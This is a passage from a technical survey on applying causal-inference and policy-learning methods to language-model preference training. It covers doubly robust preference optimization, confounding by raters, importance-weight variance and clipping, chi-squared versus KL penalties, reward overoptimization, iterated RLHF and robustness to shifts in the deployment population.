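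They tested the methods on Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 judging pairs of generated texts. In one task, writing less hateful comments, the doubly robust version beat a method that used only the outcome model. The other task was to write texts that increased readers' support for American help to Hong Kong's democracy protesters. Readers' responses were hard to predict there, and plain weighting beat the doubly robust version.

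In a further test, they trained the outcome model on Hong Kong responses with the sign reversed, so that it predicted low support where support was high. The win rate fell significantly for the method that relied on this model, but not for the doubly robust version. The reversed model is about as wrong as an outcome model can be, so this is a strong test of one half of double robustness, the protection against a wrong outcome model.

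Using GPT-4 as the judge adds some uncertainty. On 200 pairs of texts, its agreement with human annotators was 0.22 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was only 0.17, so GPT-4 was as good a judge as another person, but people hardly agreed on which text was more persuasive.

### Estimating a win rate

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the method to comparisons. Their goal is to maximise the probability that a response from the new policy π beats one from the reference policy. Each record contains a prompt x, two independent responses a and b from the reference policy, and a label Z that equals 1 if a wins and 0 if b wins. Let g(x, a, b) be the probability that a wins, and let w(a) = π(a | x) / ref(a | x). There are three ways to estimate the win rate:

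- **Direct.** Draw a new response c from π, use a fitted preference model ĝ to predict its chances against a and against b, and average the two: ½ · [ ĝ(x, c, a) + ĝ(x, c, b) ].
- **Weighted.** Use the recorded choice and no preference model: ½ · [ w(a) · Z + w(b) · (1 − Z) ].
- **Combined.** Add a correction to the direct estimate: ½ · [ w(a) − w(b) ] · [ Z − ĝ(x, a, b) ].

The developer averages the chosen quantity over all records, counting each comparison twice. Both responses come from the same policy, so either can stand in for the new model's response with the other as its opponent, and swapping their roles reverses the result. Using both versions reduces the variance, and if the models are correct, the combined estimate has the smallest possible variance in large samples.

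For example, suppose the reference policy chooses responses A and B with equal probability and the new policy chooses A 80% of the time. Raters prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, and two identical responses tie. The new policy's true win rate is 56%. A preference model that rates A and B as equally good gives a direct estimate of 50%, and the correction adds the missing 6 points. If the developer also wrongly believes that the reference policy chose A only 40% of the time, the combined estimate is 58.3%, and weighting alone gives 66.7%.

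Double robustness is a property of the win rate estimate and doesn't justify choosing win rate as the goal. In the earlier 70/30 case, even a perfect estimate favours the majority's response.

### The bounds for PPO, DPO and the combined method

Xu and colleagues call their training method doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). It maximises the combined estimate minus a KL penalty. Assuming the Bradley-Terry model, they derive upper bounds on how much average reward each method loses compared with the best policy. All the bounds include a sampling term that grows with the complexity of the policy class, which makes them numerically uninformative for a full language model, and a term for the KL penalty. They differ in how they depend on errors in the fitted models:

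| Method | Term from errors in the fitted models | Size if both errors are 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Error in the reward model | 0.1 |
| DPO | Error in the reference policy | 0.1 |
| DRPO | Product of the two errors | 0.01 |

The last column leaves out constants, which depend on the largest value of w and can be enormous for long texts. If the developer knows the reference policy exactly, the term is zero for both DPO and DRPO. DRPO's theoretical advantage over DPO is therefore greatest when the source of the responses is uncertain. Without the Bradley-Terry model, DRPO has a similar bound on the loss in win rate, in which the preference model's error replaces the reward error.

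The term for DPO may also overstate its weakness, because DPO uses the reference policy as the starting point for its KL penalty, not as a propensity. If the policy class is flexible enough to represent any reward, DPO can recover the correct differences in reward from any reference policy that gives every response some probability. A wrong reference policy then pulls the trained policy towards the wrong starting point, but this effect vanishes as the penalty weakens. With a restricted policy class, the loss from a wrong reference policy can persist.

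### Tests on film reviews, summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues tested the win-rate estimate in a case where they knew the true win rate. They fine-tuned a small language model to continue film reviews from the first five words and used it as the reference policy. They simulated the raters' choices from true rewards supplied by a sentiment classifier. They then trained a second model with DPO to write more positive reviews. Its true win rate against the reference policy was 0.681.

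They estimated this number from recorded comparisons in 500 simulations, with the preference model and the reference policy each either right or wrong. The wrong preference model returned a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error was large and hardly shrank beyond 800 comparisons. It was much smaller when either one was right, and close to zero when both were right and there were 1,500 comparisons.

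They repeated the exercise with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the square root of each mean squared error they reported, which gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Models | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Wrong preference model | 15.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Wrong reference policy | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
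| Both wrong | 51.5 | 26.3 | 20.8 | 21.4 |

The ordering agrees with the theory at the larger sample sizes. In the second row, however, the error levels off at about 13 points, when it should keep falling because the reference policy is correct. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues capped w at 100 to prevent extreme weights. The cap reduces noise but also removes part of the correction, so a wrong preference model still biases the estimate.

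They capped w at 2.5 during training, which limits the correction further. They first trained models with about 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reference policy was misspecified because its developers had fine-tuned it on a filtered subset of the data. DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO, and its win rates against seven variants of DPO ranged from 57.5% to 98.5%.

The results were closer on dialogue, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best. On a broader set of instructions, DRPO's length-corrected win rate against the model before preference training was 86.4%, compared with 92.2% for a DPO variant designed for noisy labels.

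Language models judged all these comparisons, GPT-4o-mini for summaries and dialogue and GPT-4 Turbo for the broader set. The results therefore show which responses these models chose, and the raters who supplied the training data might disagree. For summaries, the instructions told the judge to prefer the shorter one if it was clear and kept the main idea. In one published example, the original post says students spent two weeks looking for a boy. Both summaries get the length of the search wrong, with DPO's saying about four years and DRPO's saying four weeks. The judge chose DRPO's and praised its clarity.

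### When users write their own prompts

The methods so far correct for bias from which responses the data contain. Who rates those responses is another source of bias. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, define the treatment as the prompt and both responses together. Assuming no confounding then means assuming that raters' preferences are unrelated to the texts they see. This assumption fails when users write their own prompts and rate the answers.

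Their example is a chatbot used by medical experts and laypeople. Experts ask more niche questions, which lead to answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more. Suppose experts make up 10% of users but 90% of those who ask niche questions, and that 80% of experts and 30% of laypeople prefer the technical answer. The technical answer then wins 75% of recorded comparisons on niche questions, but it would win only 35% if a random sample of all users judged the same answers.

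The right figure depends on whom the developer wants to serve. If the same mix of people keeps asking niche questions, it is 75%. The chatbot drew both responses at random given the prompt, so the comparison is fair for the people who wrote that prompt. In terms of the treatment problem, the prompt describes the patient and only the response is the treatment. The 75% figure is misleading if laypeople start to ask niche questions, or if the reward model applies the experts' preference for jargon to everyday health questions.

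Confounding can also arise within a single prompt. If a chatbot remembers which users are doctors and gives them more technical answers, doctors will supply most of the ratings of technical answers, even when laypeople ask the same question. The developer can correct for this by recording everything about the user that influenced the response and treating it as part of x.

If the records show who is an expert, the developer can also estimate what all users would prefer. Weighting experts' ratings by 0.1/0.9 and laypeople's by 0.9/0.1 changes the 75% to 35%. But this estimate relies heavily on the few laypeople who asked niche questions, and the developer can't make it if no laypeople did.

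### Overlap in features

Since overlap can't hold for exact texts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features such as topic, truthfulness, tone and length. *Latent sufficiency* means a rater's reward depends on the texts only through these features. *Latent positivity* means every combination of features of the prompt and the two responses has a positive probability of appearing in the data. Latent positivity must hold for each type of rater if the analysis distinguishes types. A developer can then predict the choice between two new responses from earlier choices between responses with the same features.

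Latent positivity fails if, for instance, every answer to a professional question is formal. The data then can't show whether raters like formality or simply expect it at work. A longer list of features makes sufficiency more plausible but latent positivity harder to satisfy, since 20 yes-or-no features already have about a million combinations for a single response.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities, to measure the effect of near-violations. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and chose training pairs so that differences in the two qualities had a given correlation. They then tested reward models on similar pairs and on pairs in which the two qualities conflicted.

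| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on similar data would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy falls by less than 2 points there, compared with almost 7 on the conflicting pairs. Only conflicting pairs show how much weight raters give to each quality, and they become rarer as the correlation between the two qualities rises. If the differences are normally distributed, half of all pairs conflict at a correlation of 0, but only 14% do at 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

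Their other experiment examined confounding by the rater's objective. It used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that every pair had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% (no relation) to 100% (as in the original data). They then tested the reward models on mismatched cases, such as a rater who cares about helpfulness judging answers to a harmful request.

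They compared three designs, each of which took the rater's objective as input. The basic model processed the objective together with the text. The two-headed model first summarised the text and then applied a separate reward function for each objective. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the objective from the summary, and training discouraged summaries that allowed this prediction.

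| Objective matches prompt type in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs helped only when the training data contained some mismatched cases. Without any, all three models did little better than guessing. When 10% of the training cases were mismatched, the adversarial model achieved about half the improvement that came with complete randomisation, so a developer may need to reassign only a small share of prompts.

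In all three designs the rater's objective was known, but real data rarely record it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from demographics and past behaviour. Without such information, unmeasured confounding remains, and a doubly robust estimate would not remove it.

### Logging probabilities and assigning prompts

A developer who generates the responses can calculate the propensity of each one, whereas an analyst of hospital records doesn't know how likely a doctor was to prescribe another drug. A language model computes the probability of each word-piece as it writes, and multiplying these gives the propensity of the whole response. The developer has to save the probabilities as adjusted by any sampling settings, along with the model version and any hidden instructions. If the log includes everything the model saw,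 random sampling also rules out unmeasured influences on the choice of response.

Developers can also assign prompts to raters at random, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the gold standard when the raters represent the population. The prompts that raters see then no longer depend on their preferences. But raters have to judge answers to questions they did not ask, and a layperson may be unable to tell whether a technical answer is good. One compromise is to keep the users' own ratings and have randomly assigned raters judge a sample of the same responses. Comparing the two sets would help developers see where ratings depend on who gives them, but it would not tell them whose judgement to follow.

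These advantages disappear when the responses come from unknown sources. Xu and colleagues point out that public datasets often contain responses from a model other than the one being trained, or from several models. If developers know which model wrote each response and can still run it with the same settings, they can recover the propensities. Otherwise, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the reference policy by fine-tuning a language model on the recorded responses.

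Such an estimate has to be extremely accurate, because overstating the probability of every word-piece by 1% overstates the probability of a 200-piece response by a factor of more than seven. The win-rate formulas also assume that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same policy. That assumption fails if a dataset pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Double robustness then offers little protection, and the estimate depends mainly on the preference model.

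## When the trained model leaves the data behind

Logged propensities record how likely the old model was to write each response, but they don't supply ratings of responses it never wrote. Training changes what the model writes, so it moves the model away from its own data. This movement has a limit in a drug trial. If half of the patients got the drug, no patient's inverse-propensity weight can exceed 2. For a language model, the weight of a response is π(a | x)/ref(a | x). If the new model makes every word-piece in a 200-piece response 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

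### Variance and clipping

A weighted estimate becomes noisier as the average squared weight grows. Suppose the reference policy writes 200 tokens, choosing each from two equally likely options, and the new model chooses the first option a little more often.

| New model's chance of the first option | KL divergence | Largest weight | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.25 | 17,000 | 1.6 |
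| 55% | 1.0 | 190 million | 7.3 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 7 × 10^15 | 2,550 |

Judging by the largest weight alone exaggerates the problem. In the first row, that weight belongs to a text with a probability of 2^(−200), which will never turn up, and the estimate is only slightly noisier than one from fresh responses. In the last row, a million recorded ratings are worth roughly 400 fresh ones. A typical recorded response there has a weight of 0.017, and the estimate depends on the 3 in 1,000 that resemble the new model's writing. A small sample may contain none of them, in which case the estimated welfare is usually too low and its standard error is misleadingly small.

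The usual remedy is *clipping*, which reduces every weight above a cap to the cap. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers include a worked example, and raters approve 80% of these answers and 50% of the rest. Raters would approve 65% of answers from a new model that includes an example half the time. With 1,000 ratings, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, because answers with examples have a weight of 50. A cap of 10 lowers the standard error to 3 points, but the estimate then averages 33% instead of 65%, however many ratings the developer collects. Clipping usually biases a doubly robust estimate less, because the cap affects only the correction to the outcome model's prediction.

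### Choosing the highest lower bound

An alternative to clipping is to keep the estimate as it is and change how the planner chooses between policies. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) starts from a weakness of empirical welfare maximization, which picks the policy with the highest estimate. If a bad policy's actions have tiny propensities, its estimate is noisy and can be the highest by luck, even when the data cover the best policy well. The usual guarantees therefore require overlap for every policy in the class.

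Jin and colleagues instead maximize a lower confidence bound,

V̂(π) − k · s(π)

where s(π) measures the uncertainty of the estimate and k is a multiplier. Suppose k is large enough that no policy's estimation error exceeds k · s(π). If b is the best policy and c the chosen one, then

V(c) ≥ V̂(c) − k · s(c) ≥ V̂(b) − k · s(b) ≥ V(b) − 2k · s(b)

The middle step holds because c has the highest lower bound. Regret is therefore at most 2k · s(b), which depends only on the uncertainty of the best policy. If the data cover the best policy poorly, then by the same argument c is still nearly as good as any policy they cover well.

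The algorithm estimates V̂ with doubly robust scores and known propensities. It sets s(π) to the largest of three measures of uncertainty, one of which is

(1/n) · √( Σ 1 / e(π(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ) )

This measure uses the propensity of the action the policy would choose, whether or not the patient got it. A policy that relies on rare actions therefore gets a large penalty even if the sample contains no extreme weights. Because the penalty isn't a sum over patients, standard search algorithms can't handle it directly. Jin and colleagues replace it with a sum that approximates it near the current policy, search for the best decision tree, and repeat.

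If the best policy's actions always had a propensity of at least C, regret is of order √(v/(C · n)), apart from logarithmic factors, where v is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two actions. No method has a better worst-case rate, but the constants are far too large for practical use. For v = 10 and an evenly split trial of 10,000 people, the theory requires k to be about 150, and the bound on regret is about 4 when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. In practice, Jin and colleagues choose k by cross-validation.

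The method was tested on 33 public classification datasets, converted into treatment problems with simulated, adaptive data collection. It beat the usual method on many of them when the probability of choosing neglected actions fell quickly, and did about as well when it fell slowly. In simulations where the data rarely included the best actions, neither method learned a good policy.

The method needs known propensities, which a developer has if they logged the model's probabilities. Jin and colleagues leave estimated propensities to future work, because actions with tiny propensities appear too rarely for anyone to tell how wrong the estimates are.

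### A lower bound that the planner can report

In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of rule, with the ordinary standard error as s(π). They choose k by simulating the estimation errors of all policies together, recording the largest standardized error in each simulation, and taking the 95th percentile of those values. All the lower bounds then hold at once with about 95% probability, so the planner can report the chosen policy's bound without further correction for having selected it as the best.

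They applied the rule to social programmes in the United States, dividing a budget among programmes for the same age group. Each programme's return is the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost.

| Recipients | Rule | Allocation | Estimated return | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 | Highest estimate | Holistic Wrap-around Services | 1.39 | 1.11 | −2.14 |
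| Over 25 | Highest lower bound | 97% Medicaid for single adults, 3% job training | about 1.17 | about 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 25 and under | Highest estimate | Head Start (preschool) | 1.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 25 and under | Highest lower bound | About half Head Start, half Wisconsin Scholars Grant | 1.64 | about 0.30 | 0.76 |

For adults, the rule's choice has a slightly lower estimated return, but the estimate is much more precise. For younger recipients, the estimates for both leading programmes are imprecise, and splitting the budget between them helps because independent errors partly cancel. Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from published intervals and assumed that the programmes' errors are independent. Their bounds also leave out uncertainty about how the original studies forecast benefits.

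The rule assumes approximately normal errors, which is unrealistic when a few huge weights dominate an estimate. Jin and colleagues' penalty suits that case better because it uses the propensities directly.

The policy with the highest lower confidence bound on welfare isn't always the best one. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (Ponomarev and Semenova, 2024) gives an example in which outcomes vary much more without treatment than with it, and the best policy leaves one of two groups untreated. In a version with 10,000 people, equal groups and an even split between treatment and control, the best policy has a welfare of 0.50 and a 95% lower bound that averages about 0.445. Treating everyone has a welfare of 0.49, but its lower bound averages about 0.467.

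A lower-bound rule can therefore reject a better policy because it is new. A planner using this rule would adopt the policy after seeing enough good data, unlike a planner who maximizes the lowest possible welfare, but the rule includes no step for collecting that data.

### What the alignment penalties limit

The KL penalty in RLHF resembles a lower-bound rule, since it subtracts more from policies that are further from the reference. But it averages the logarithm of the weight, and the logarithm grows slowly even when the weight becomes huge. Suppose a new model moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy would write once in 10^20 attempts. The weight of that response is 10^18, but the KL divergence is only about 0.4. No set of ratings will include the response, so its predicted reward is an extrapolation.

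*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the weight itself over the new model's responses. In the example this average is 10^16, so the same move would incur an extremely large penalty. The paper calls this average a coverage coefficient. It equals the average squared weight over the reference policy's responses, shown in the last column of the first table.

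This is a sensible quantity to penalize because it limits how much reward errors can grow. If w is the weight, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π = E_ref[ w · |error| ] ≤ √( E_ref[w²] · E_ref[error²] )

The coverage coefficient bounds how much worse a reward model can be on the new model's responses than on the reference policy's. Penalizing this coefficient is a form of pessimism.

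The penalties also lead to different policies. With a KL penalty, the weight of a response grows exponentially with its reward. With a chi-squared penalty alone, it is

w = max( 0, 1 + (r − λ)/β )

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards span a range of 2 and β is 0.1, the largest weight can reach 485 million under KL but only 21 under chi-squared. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, combines both penalties. The KL part keeps every probability positive, which lets them train directly on comparisons by changing one line of DPO.

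The paper illustrates the difference with a small example. The reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. Every other response has reward 0. With n = 1,000, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, so the developer may pick the wrong one as the best. The table shows what happens in that case.

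| Penalty | Safe response | Wrongly favoured response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| KL, β = 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.05 | 99% | 1% | 0.50 |

A stronger KL penalty avoids the disaster, but it also leaves more probability on ordinary bad responses.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy π* up to a loss of order

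e^(2R) · √( C(π*) · log|Π| / n )

apart from a factor that depends on the range of rewards the policy class allows. Here R is the range of true rewards, C(π*) is the coverage coefficient of π*, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Like Jin and colleagues' result, this guarantee requires coverage only of the policy that the developer hopes to match. But it assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and for general preferences Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind. The factor e^(2R) is already about 22,000 for R = 5.

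Whether lower-bound rules carry over to alignment depends on how well the data cover a good policy. Coverage looks poor when measured over whole texts. In the last row of the first table, reward errors could grow by a factor of up to √2,550, or about 50, after a modest change to each word-piece. Coverage is easier to achieve for features of texts, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao used in 2023 in a simpler setting where the list of features is known. According to Huang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed that PPO and DPO need data that cover every policy in this setting, and proposed a pessimistic method that needs coverage only of the policy it is compared with. To apply this approach to a language model, a developer would have to assume that the features capture everything raters care about.

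### Reward overoptimization

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, when a developer optimizes a fixed reward model, the predicted reward usually keeps rising while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls. This is *overoptimization*, the language-model version of picking a policy because its estimated value is too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied overoptimization in 2023 by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the comparisons used to fit a smaller reward model, and later scores the trained policy. Because its scores are treated as the truth, the design separates errors in the learned reward from errors in the ratings. Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

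One pessimistic approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. A response that only one model scores highly then gains little, though the method fails if all the models make the same mistake.

### Retraining the reward model on old ratings

Another remedy, drawn from covariate-shift methods, is to refit the reward model with more weight on responses that the current policy is likely to write. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) train the policy, refit the reward model this way on the original comparisons, and then continue training.

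Weights can help even with unlimited data if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward. A straight line fitted to one part of a curve differs from the best line for another part. If the reward model could represent the true reward exactly, unlimited data from the reference policy would be enough without weights.

A comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' ratios, so two responses with ratios of 17,000 give a weight of about 300 million. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. To control the variance, they raise the weights to the power 0.001. This removes almost all of the theoretical correction, since a weight of 300 million becomes 1.02 and a weight of 10^(−70) becomes 0.85.

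The results were nevertheless good. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries, judged by the gold model, rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with three stages of the new method. Both figures are averages of three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

A single-run comparison gives some idea of where the gain came from.

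| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing only the starting point of the KL penalty produced most of the gain from two stages and about two thirds of the gain from three. Weakening the original penalty instead did not match the full method. Because the flattened weights are so close to 1, these experiments are better evidence for training in stages than for importance weighting.

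### A prompt part and a policy part

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument to prompts and responses together. They bound the error in average reward by

C(prompts) · C(policy) · (root-mean-square reward error on the training distribution)

The first factor is the root mean square of each prompt's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the rating data. The second is the root mean square of the response weights, taken for the prompt where it is largest.

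Suppose coding questions make up 10% of rated prompts and 50% of prompts in use. The prompt factor is then 1.67. If the new model chooses the first option 55% of the time in the earlier example, the policy factor is 2.7, and a reward error of 0.05 can grow to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it chooses that option 60% of the time, the bound on the error is 4.2, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1 on this scale.

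These are upper bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller, and we can't calculate the last factor because nobody observes the true reward. The split still helps in choosing a remedy. Rating the new model's responses reduces the policy part, while a change in what users ask requires ratings on different prompts.

### Collecting fresh ratings

After a drug trial ends, an analyst can't give the recommended treatment to the same patients, but a developer can have the current model answer the old prompts again and ask raters to judge the new responses. Each new response has a weight of 1 for that model. Collecting ratings throughout training also means the model changes less between rounds. If a response's weight reaches 17,000 over five equal steps, its weight in each step is about 7.

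Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. They ran four rounds, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and for most methods performance improved less after the third.

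Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, probably because old data still show which responses are bad after the policy has stopped producing them. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was robust but limited how far training could go. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often did not recover from early overoptimization. The models were small and the labels were simulated, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current systems with human raters.

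The closest method in economics is the adaptive experiment for policy choice, which Kasy and Sautmann proposed in 2021. The experimenter enrols people in waves. After each wave, they calculate the probability p that each treatment is the best, and assign the next wave in proportion to p(1 − p). Three treatments with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% get 44%, 39% and 17% of the next wave. Most of the new data therefore concern the leading candidates, which helps the experimenter choose well at the end. Jin and colleagues' theory supports the same priority, because a lower-bound rule needs good coverage of the best policy but works even with little data on bad ones.

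An adaptive experiment starts with a fixed list of treatments, so the experimenter can keep testing one that did badly in the first wave. But once a language model stops writing a certain kind of answer, it produces no new examples for raters to judge. A developer can guard against this by including some responses from earlier models in every round of rating.

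## Deploying to people and prompts the data did not cover

Training changes a model's responses. Deployment can also change the prompts it receives and the people it serves. A study has *external validity* if its results hold outside the population it sampled, and even well-run trials can lack it. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, mention antidepressant trials, which rely on volunteers who may respond differently from other patients. Chatbot developers have a similar problem when their raters are paid workers and their users are the general public.

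*Covariate shift* changes the mix of cases, such as the share of prompts about coding, but not the effect of each action in each case. It is easy to confuse with *preference shift*, which changes how people judge the same response to the same prompt.

### When a new mix of cases is harmless

Let m(x, a) be the average outcome of action a in case x, and let q(x) be the share of such cases in the new population. The welfare of a policy d is then

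V(d) = Σ q(x) · m(x, d(x))

A planner who may use any policy can maximise each term separately. The share q(x) affects how much a case counts but not which action is best for it, so the best policy stays the same when the mix of cases changes.

This stops being true when the class of policies is restricted. In the earlier example, the average outcome for the young is 6 with treatment and 4 without. For the old, it is 3 with treatment and 5 without. Suppose 60% of the trial's participants are young, compared with 30% of the people the planner will serve.

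| Policy | Welfare with 60% young | Welfare with 30% young |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only the young | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Treat everyone | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Treat no one | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Treating only the young is best in both populations. But if the law forbids using age, treating everyone does best in the trial, and that leaves the new population 0.8 points worse off than treating no one. A larger trial with the same mix of ages would only make the planner more confident in the wrong choice.

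The exact RLHF solution behaves like an unrestricted policy in that its answer to one prompt doesn't depend on how common other prompts are. This holds for a fixed penalty β, but not if the developer sets one KL budget for all prompts together.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability on every prompt. On some prompts one response is better by 1, and on the rest the two are equally good. With an average budget of 0.1 for moving away from the reference policy, the best policy uses the whole budget on the prompts where one response is better. If these make up half of all prompts, it gives the better response on them 81% of the time. If they make up a quarter, it can move further from the reference policy on each and gives the better response 91% of the time.

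A mismatch between training and deployment prompts also does more harm in real training than in the exact solution. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving its answers to common prompts can worsen its answers to rare ones. Rare prompts also have few ratings. If a topic makes up 0.1% of a million comparisons, the developer has only 1,000 comparisons on it, even if half of all users later ask about it.

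### Reweighting to a known population

A planner who knows the new mix can correct for it by weighting each person in the trial by

(share of x in the target population) / (share of x in the trial)

and multiplying this by the usual inverse-propensity weight. In the example, the young get a weight of 0.5 and the old a weight of 1.75. The trial data then give the correct welfare of 3.9 for treating everyone and 4.7 for treating no one. The planner needs the characteristics of people in the target population, but not their outcomes. With many characteristics, they can train a classifier to tell the two populations apart and calculate the weights from its predicted odds.

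This fails if the trial excluded some kinds of people altogether, as clinical trials often exclude patients with other illnesses. It also fails if an unrecorded factor influences both who joins the trial and how they fare. Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, therefore allow the estimated odds to be wrong by up to a factor Γ. They then calculate an upper limit on a new person's loss that holds with a chosen probability.

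Nobody can observe Γ, but recorded factors can help in choosing a plausible value. In data on seafood consumption and mercury in the blood, Ek and Zachariah left out age, income or education and found that the estimated odds changed by at most a factor of 2. If no unrecorded factor matters more than these three, a Γ between 1.5 and 2 is credible.

Reweighting works well for prompts because a developer can usually collect new ones from a running chatbot without asking anyone to rate them. In the earlier example, coding questions rise from 10% of rated prompts to 50% of prompts in use, so each coding comparison gets a weight of 5 and every other comparison a weight of 0.56. Rating more coding answers is better than reweighting because it adds information instead of counting the old ratings five times.

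### Preparing for an unknown population

When the target population is unknown, a planner can list the populations that seem possible and choose the policy whose worst-case welfare across them is highest. This is called *distributionally robust* policy learning. *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (Adjaho and Christensen, 2022) describes a version by Mo, Qi and Liu (2021) that lets the mix of characteristics vary within a chosen distance of the trial's, but holds the distribution of outcomes fixed for people with the same characteristics.

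In the example without age, suppose the young could make up anywhere from 30% to 70% of the target population. Treating everyone guarantees a welfare of at least 3.9 and treating no one guarantees at least 4.3, so the robust choice is to treat no one. If the planner could use age, treating only the young would be best for every mix. Robustness to the mix of cases therefore matters only when the policy class is restricted.

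Lei and colleagues study unrestricted policies, so they focus on shifts in outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics. In their model, a person's chance of joining the trial may depend on these characteristics in any way. Hidden factors may raise or lower this chance by at most a factor Γ. Within a group of similar people, the lowest possible average outcome in the target population is then

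(1/Γ) · average + (1 − 1/Γ) · average of the worst-off share 1/(Γ + 1)

The last term is the worst-off average that Fan and colleagues use to measure welfare. It appears because the trial may have recruited too few of the people who do badly.

Suppose that, in one such group, a third of the people score 0 with treatment and the rest score 9, while everyone scores 5 without it. With Γ = 2, the target population's average with treatment could be anywhere from 3 to 7.5.

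| Choice | Average in the trial | Lowest possible average | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Don't treat | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Not treating maximises both the lowest average outcome and the guaranteed gain over a status quo of no treatment, while treating minimises the highest regret. Lei and colleagues argue that gain and regret are more relevant in practice, because the lowest average can depend on populations where every policy does badly.

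### A distance with a meaning

These methods all need a limit on how different the target population may be. Many authors measure the difference by KL divergence, but Adjaho and Christensen show that it ignores how far apart the values are. Suppose 80% of students in a study live 2 miles from school, 10% live 1 mile away and 10% live 10 miles away. In one new population 80% live 1 mile away, and in another 80% live 10 miles away, with 10% at each of the other two distances. The KL divergence from the study is 1.46 for both. If nobody in the study had lived 10 miles away, it would be infinite for both, so no finite limit on KL divergence would include either population.

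Adjaho and Christensen instead use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average change in people's characteristics and outcomes that would turn one population into the other. Counting only distance to school, the Wasserstein distance is 0.7 for the first new population and 5.6 for the second. They consider every population within a distance ε of the trial. If outcomes have no upper or lower limit, the largest possible difference between the average treatment effect in the trial and in one of these populations is exactly ε. A planner can therefore choose ε by asking how much the effect might change.

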